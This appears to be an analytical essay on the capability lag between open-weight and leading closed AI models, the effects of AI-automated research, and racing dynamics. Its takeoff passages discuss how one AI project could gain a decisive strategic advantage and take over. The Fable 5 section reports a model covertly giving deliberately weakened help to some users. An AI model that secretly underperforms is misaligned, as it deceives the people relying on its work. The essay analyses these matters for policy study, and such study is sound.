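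One company's safeguards do little if a rival can turn to another company's model. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Developers of open-weight models have even less control, because anyone can use them to generate answers on their own computers. American companies benefit from this too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write some of the early training data for its own model.

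## How far behind the leaders their rivals are

Followers can learn a leader's methods from papers, new staff and the leader's own products, but they still have to turn what they learn into a model. Researchers measure how long this takes by comparing finished models. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

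Most leading companies keep their best models closed, so the best open-weight model is a convenient proxy for what their rivals can do. The proxy is imperfect because Alibaba and other followers also keep some strong models closed.

### One score from many tests

A single test can't track progress for long, because it stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many tests. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each test. In the usual form of such a curve, a model with ability *C* can expect a score of

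1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test with difficulty *D* and steepness *s*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. It requires at least four results for each model.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

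Suppose one model has an ability of 150 and another 158, and *s* is 0.2. On a test with a difficulty of 150, they would score 50 and 83 percent. On an easier test with a difficulty of 130, they would score 98.2 and 99.6 percent. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 33 percentage points on the first test and 1.4 on the second.

When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

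### From points to months

Edwards and Emberson measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these samples.

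That standard is lenient, since a model can meet it even if it is probably weaker. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

They also measured the capability gap on each date. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The best scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, four months of progress equals 5 points, which is below the interval, and six months equals 7.5, which is within it. The stricter six-month lag therefore fits the measured gap much better and is safer for converting between months and points.

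Lag and gap also respond differently when a leader improves suddenly. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while the best model then on general sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points. Kimi K2.6's lag grew by only three days, because lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's current score. A leader can therefore make a large advance without lengthening the measured lag until months later.

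The increase from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models are falling behind. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. Scores on the index have also changed between editions. In October 2025, Epoch compared an average gap of 7 points to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 edition those two models are less than 3 points apart.

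### Changes of lead

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

Some of these changes were between two models from the same company. Among models on general sale, the top score alternated between Google and OpenAI from November 2025 to April 2026, but twice one OpenAI model replaced another. Some of the changes may also be due to measurement error. GPT-5.4 Pro passed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.1 points, which is less than a month's progress and well within the margin of error.

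The small margins are still evidence against any one company having a lasting advantage. At the end of April 2026, the best models on general sale from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159.4, 156.6, 156.2 and 155.1. Based on the estimated scores, Meta's model, Muse Spark, was about two months behind when it came out. A company that had found a method worth a year of progress and used it in its products should have scored well above the others.

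### Why other tests give other lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro shortly after its release in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On its own set, CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of the scores show where the difference comes from:

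| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
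| CTF-Archive-Diamond (breaking into software) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro keeps up on the first three tests, which are public, and falls well behind on the two whose questions CAISI or another tester keeps private. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or let its questions get into the training data. Epoch finds that open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests, and thinks their developers may tune more aggressively to public ones. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public test of breaking into software. The first two tests are also too easy to show differences between these models, like the test with a difficulty of 130 in the example above.

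CAISI's overall scores come from a model similar to Epoch's, with equal weight for each of five subjects. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI is an agency of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

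Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was about as capable as a six-month-old OpenAI model overall and a four-month-old Anthropic model on cyber tasks. Z.ai had placed it roughly between Anthropic's two most recent Opus models on coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, 19 points below the newer of the two.

Whether the gap looks large enough to matter can depend on the test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence based on LiveBench, a collection of tests on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave scores from an index compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored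 47 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

The gap on that index was smaller in June, when GLM-5.2 had 51 points and the leader had 60. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The increase from 9 points to 18 isn't a clean measure of a growing gap, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index in between, making more use of data that developers can't see so that it would be harder to game. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, but this is a guess about the effects of chip controls and safeguards against distillation.

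### Catching up with each generation

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one set of tests can't measure the lag over several years, because each test belongs to a particular period. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks with tools. For each era, they picked the tests that mattered at the time and ran most of them themselves. The tests for the first era included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises.

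Researchers found that the gap moves in cycles. One company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. In each era, open-weight models matched the first closed model in half the time it had taken them in the previous era.

Three eras give only two comparisons, which is very little evidence for a trend. The researchers also say they chose the tests partly by personal taste. And because they measure from the first model of each generation, rivals can get faster at matching that model while remaining just as far behind the newest one. DeepSeek, for example, matched o1 only after OpenAI had announced o3.

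### Long tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 fairly narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than the headline range suggests, finishing behind Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among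 the best cyber models even of its own time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model that looks closer to the leaders on general tests than on long tasks. In July it ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), though newer models had pushed it to ninth by mid-September. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that on The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

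Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model with a 98.5 percent chance of getting each of 32 steps right will finish about 62 percent of the time, while one with a 93 percent chance will finish about 10 percent of the time. Real models, though, tend to stall at particular hard steps, and AISI can't tell whether they lack hacking skill or lose track of a long plan. AISI also treats the networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks.

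More recent results are also at the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October comparison in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI and Epoch used different cyber tests, so their results can't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

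### The same ability for less money

None of these lags takes account of price, which matters if a lead means doing something at a given cost. Across tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. The Hindustan Times reported a similar spread across Artificial Analysis's tests in July: $0.04 per task for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable.

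The price gap is less dramatic when the American model is also cheap. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had about the same overall ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, but the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. A low price also doesn't prove that the developer has more efficient methods, because any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, and that competition keeps profit margins thin.

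### What a lag leaves open

The lag between released models can understate the true lag, because leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. It can also overstate the difference for some users. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, but the same models may refuse if a member of the public asks them to attack a network.

The length of a lag also doesn't show how a rival caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If efficiency improves tenfold a year across the field, shared progress would explain a factor of about 3 over that period. The remaining factor of almost 4 could come from Moonshot's own research, distillation, tuning to tests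 or errors in the estimates. The index score would be the same in each case, but only a company with good research of its own could expect to keep up if leaders stopped publishing and blocked distillation.

People also use the lag to judge how long a leader could slow down without losing its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead. In Gan's model, though, a leader can stop for longer than the lag and still be ahead. Qian also points out that over the past year, evaluations kept finding Chinese models months behind, while many people in Washington still believed China was about to catch up.

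The short lags are weaker evidence that a small team could join the leaders, because most of the companies that stay within a few months of the leaders are not small. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, so it can raise money on a scale that few start-ups can. DeepSeek is closer to a small team. Qian reports that it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but its reported stock of chips was far more than a small team could afford.

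## Whether AI systems that do AI research widen the gap

For most of the period these measurements cover, people did nearly all AI research, using tools that any competitor could download or rent. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. If a developer's own model becomes its most important research tool, the developer can decide who else uses that tool and when.

### The lag and the length of the takeoff

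In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, rivals usually took months or years to catch up. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. So if the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and perhaps none will be far enough ahead to dominate the others. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

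Current lags leave the outcome uncertain in the same way. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about four to eight months, depending on the test. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) again uses an 18-month takeoff in which most of the progress comes near the end. When the leader finished, a rival four months behind would have been in its own takeoff for more than a year but, without leaks, would have covered only about 40 percent of the distance.

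### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could come to dominate the world even if AI progress was gradual. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario. He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought a country with a 30-year lead in technology could probably have conquered everyone else during and after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and companies often have leads of that size. He also expected a single company to leak less over a few years than a whole economy had leaked over decades.

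Christiano objected that a project that keeps its discoveries to itself still has to trade for chips, power and other companies' inventions. He expected companies that sold valuable AI to grow much faster than a company that used it only in-house. Kokotajlo replied that a leading project could run on investors' money for several years.

He later withdrew the argument for a different reason. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 private ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is a year behind. If the rival starts gaining ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks behind, and the leader needs 1,000 private ideas to stay a year ahead.

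Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the delay becomes much shorter.

A reader then asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The reader had a good point. If one army has much better weapons, getting the same weapons five weeks later doesn't help the other army unless the war lasts that long. But a leader needs time to turn a new ability into weapons, factories or sales, and five weeks may not be enough.

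Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

### A simple model of the gap

A small model can show when better research tools make a gap grow and when leaks stop it. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a leader has ability *L* and a rival has ability *R*, in points on an index like Epoch's. Each developer makes some progress because of its chips, staff and money, and some because of its own AI tools. The rival also learns from the leader:

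leader's progress per year = *a*₁ + *kL*

rival's progress per year = *a*₂ + *kR* + *s*(*L* − *R*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the yearly change in the capability gap *D*:

*b* + (*k* − *s*)*D*

Here *b* is the leader's advantage in resources (*a*₁ − *a*₂), *k* is the extra yearly progress a developer gets from each point of ability in its tools, and *s* is the leak rate. If *s* is larger than *k*, the gap settles at *b*/(*s* − *k*). If they are equal, the gap grows by *b* points every year. If *k* is larger, the gap grows faster and faster.

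The table starts with a gap of 5 points and sets *b* at 5 and *s* at 1.2.

| *k* | Growth in the leader's pace | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.6-fold a year | 8.3 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 20 |
| 1.3 | 3.7-fold a year | 10.8 | 17.2 | 40.7 | No limit |

After a year, it would be hard to tell a gap that will stop growing at 20 points from one that will never stop growing, because the two gaps, at 8.3 and 10.8 points, would both be within Epoch's range of 7 to 11 points for the average gap in early 2026. A small change in secrecy can also have a large effect when *k* is close to the leak rate, *s*. With *k* at 0.95, lowering *s* from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the final gap from 20 points to 100.

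A rival's lag behind the leader can shrink even while the gap in capability grows without limit. Suppose the leader was gaining 15 points a year before the acceleration began, so a gap of 5 points meant a lag of four months. With *k* at 1.3, the lag is less than three months after one year and about one month after two, although the gap has more than tripled. This example illustrates Kokotajlo's correction.

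The gap can grow without limit only if AI tools multiply the leader's pace by more than *e*ˢ every year, where *s* is the leak rate. At a leak rate of 1.2, the pace must grow more than 3.3-fold a year. Gan's earlier paper assumed that a six-month lead takes a year to erase, which implies a leak rate of about 1.6 and requires nearly fivefold growth. A leader that reduced the leak rate to 0.5 would need only 1.6-fold growth.

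The model leaves out a good deal:

- Improvements become harder to find, and testing them takes compute, so *k* may fall over time.
- A developer often has to train a new model before it benefits from an improvement, but the equations apply each gain at once.
- The leader may earn more from customers as it pulls ahead and spend the money on chips, which would increase *b*.
- There may be several rivals, and they can learn from one another.
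- A gap in points doesn't say how much the difference is worth to a user, who may need only tasks that both developers' models do well.

### How much AI speeds up research

To estimate *k*, an outsider would need to know how much faster a developer improves its models because of AI. Companies mostly publish figures on how much they use AI, which are easier to collect.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its employees worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that researchers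 also had much more compute.

All of these figures are self-reported, and they don't mean research is going four times as fast. Agents still did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its usage figures.

Unautomated work can limit how much AI speeds up a project. If AI does half the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 55 percent of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck.

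Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic compiled the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records. The index shows rapid automation but doesn't give a value for *k*, because a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without finishing any sooner.

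Employees' estimates come closer to measuring speed but are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much, gentic.news reports. But in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. Today's tools are far better, but it's no easier for people to judge how long a task would have taken without them.

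Anthropic has relied on its staff's opinions in safety decisions too. Early in 2026 it argued that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model.

The most direct claim that a private model gives its owner a lead comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. He wrote on 5 September that OpenAI's model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and said productivity had jumped so much that the company had brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes the remark and asks whether such a private lead grows faster than it spreads. Sottiaux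 had reason to praise a model his company had just started selling, and he was talking about when products would ship. Still, six months, if accurate, is longer than many of the lags between leading developers.

In an outside check from August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and its scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Globaia (2026) summarises the result as roughly double the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. If AI had taken two years to double a developer's pace, *k* would be about 0.35, far below either of the leak rates above. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to automate, so the effect on research as a whole may be smaller.

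Test scores were not rising any faster by spring 2026. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year, slightly below the average since April 2024. But this is weak evidence about what happened later, because OpenAI's agents did not begin to exceed its employees in working time until June.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns against treating every feedback loop as an acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology's output helps produce its next version, and AI has had such loops for a long time. The paper reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a stronger case, in which AI speeds up its own progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Full automation of research would not necessarily be enough for this, though some people have assumed it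 would. If each new model doubles the amount of research a company can do, but the next improvement takes three times as much research to find, then each improvement takes 50 percent longer than the last, even if no human is involved.

So far, developers have added AI agents and compute at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much of their progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily widen the gap, because rivals with similar tools could speed up at the same rate.

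### Who gets to use the best tools

When a leading AI company sells access to its best model, rivals can use it for research too. Liberty mentions a report that Meta, which builds its own frontier models, spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's Claude. Rivals can benefit from renting a model without first catching up with the company that made it.

How much renting the leader's models helps rivals depends on how long the leader waits before releasing them. With *k* at 0.95, rivals that use only their own models end up 20 points behind. Suppose they can instead rent each of the leader's models two months after the leader starts using it. If the leader gains 15 points a year, the rented model is 2.5 points behind the leader's latest, and the gap approaches about 6 points. At 60 points a year, the rented model is 10 points behind and the gap approaches 12. At 120 points a year, the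 rented model is no better than what the rivals have built themselves, so renting doesn't help. A delay that hardly matters today could therefore matter a great deal if progress became much faster.

The dates of a few announcements give a rough idea of the delay between a company having a model and releasing it. Anthropic's staff were judging the effect of Mythos Preview in March 2026. The public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI was running training experiments with Astra-class models by 20 July and began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than six weeks later. These are minimum figures for how long the companies had the models, and experimenting on a model isn't the same as using it for research. On 8 September, five days after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI credited a claimed proof of a famous mathematical problem to a newer,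 unreleased model that it described as much more capable than Astra.

Companies delay releases for safety as well as for competition. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic first considered Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Whatever the motive, a company that delays a release can use the model in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges that its engineers have early access to cutting-edge tools.

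Fable 5 also came with a restriction aimed at people who build large models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes the model's safety document, which listed training pipelines, software for training on many machines and chip design among the kinds of work affected. Users would get deliberately weakened help without being told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Very few customers build frontier models, so even that small share could include much of the work that matters to them.

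Researchers were furious, and Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Goldman reports that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Anthropic soon apologised for hiding the restriction but kept it in place. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, users who ask for help training a frontier model now get answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells them so.

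That still leaves a competitor with a slightly older tool, and it may be able to rent a better one from another company. The restriction may be harder on Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the South China Morning Post that they might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own models. Chan's prediction was an early one, and Anthropic later reported further attempts by Chinese developers to extract Claude's abilities.

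Leading AI developers can't always use their own best models freely. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks, OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so total use hardly changed, but OpenAI temporarily lost some of the benefit of having the strongest model.

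AI may also help advances spread to other teams faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. In 2024 models succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test. A small team can now check published work with much less skilled labour. But this helps only with published work, and the test supplies the original code, which frontier developers usually keep private.

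### If every developer shared its findings

The leak rate also affects how hard developers race. In Gan's model, three identical companies each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. A company's chance of winning is

*e*^(−*κT*) / (the sum of the same expression for all three companies),

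where *T* is the month in which it finishes and *κ* measures how much speed matters. With *κ* at 0.075, a company that finishes a year before two equally slow rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, up from one in three.

The table compares racing with two alternatives. In the second row, each company still chooses its own research share, but the prize goes to a company at random. In the third, a common rule sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff.

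| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan then supposes that every company immediately publishes its findings about capability. They all finish together, so none can improve its chance of the prize by working faster. Each company also has to consider the full danger of its research, whereas a company working separately considers only a third of the danger it adds, because each project carries a third of the total risk in the model. With full sharing, an extra piece of research moves all three companies forward and changes the danger and the finishing date in the same proportion for each. Full sharing therefore leads to the same slow pace as the common rule, without anyone having to set a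 limit.

The numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The result about sharing doesn't depend on those values, but it depends on some strong assumptions. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and both give them a reason to race again. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use whatever the companies publish.

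The model also doesn't explain why a company would start publishing. If its rivals keep their findings private, a company that publishes helps them and gets nothing back. The firms in von Hippel's study had the same problem, and they stopped trading know-how when a big contract was at stake.

Gan also assumes that three companies that pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone, because the shared effort is measured by the companies' average research share rather than their total. In practice, they could avoid repeating each other's experiments and build on each other's results, as Hanson expected. The same amount of research would then bring the dangerous stage closer, and the companies would have to cut back further to keep the same pace.

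Partial sharing could even make a race faster. In Gan's model, companies devote 11 percent of their compute to capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Leaks could cause such an increase if they are fast enough to bring a fourth company into contention but too slow to remove the advantage of being first.

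The three companies also have equal amounts of compute. If one had more, it could use the shared findings to train a larger model or serve more customers, and would still have a good chance of winning. Full publication would then give companies less reason to hurry their research, but they could still race to buy chips.
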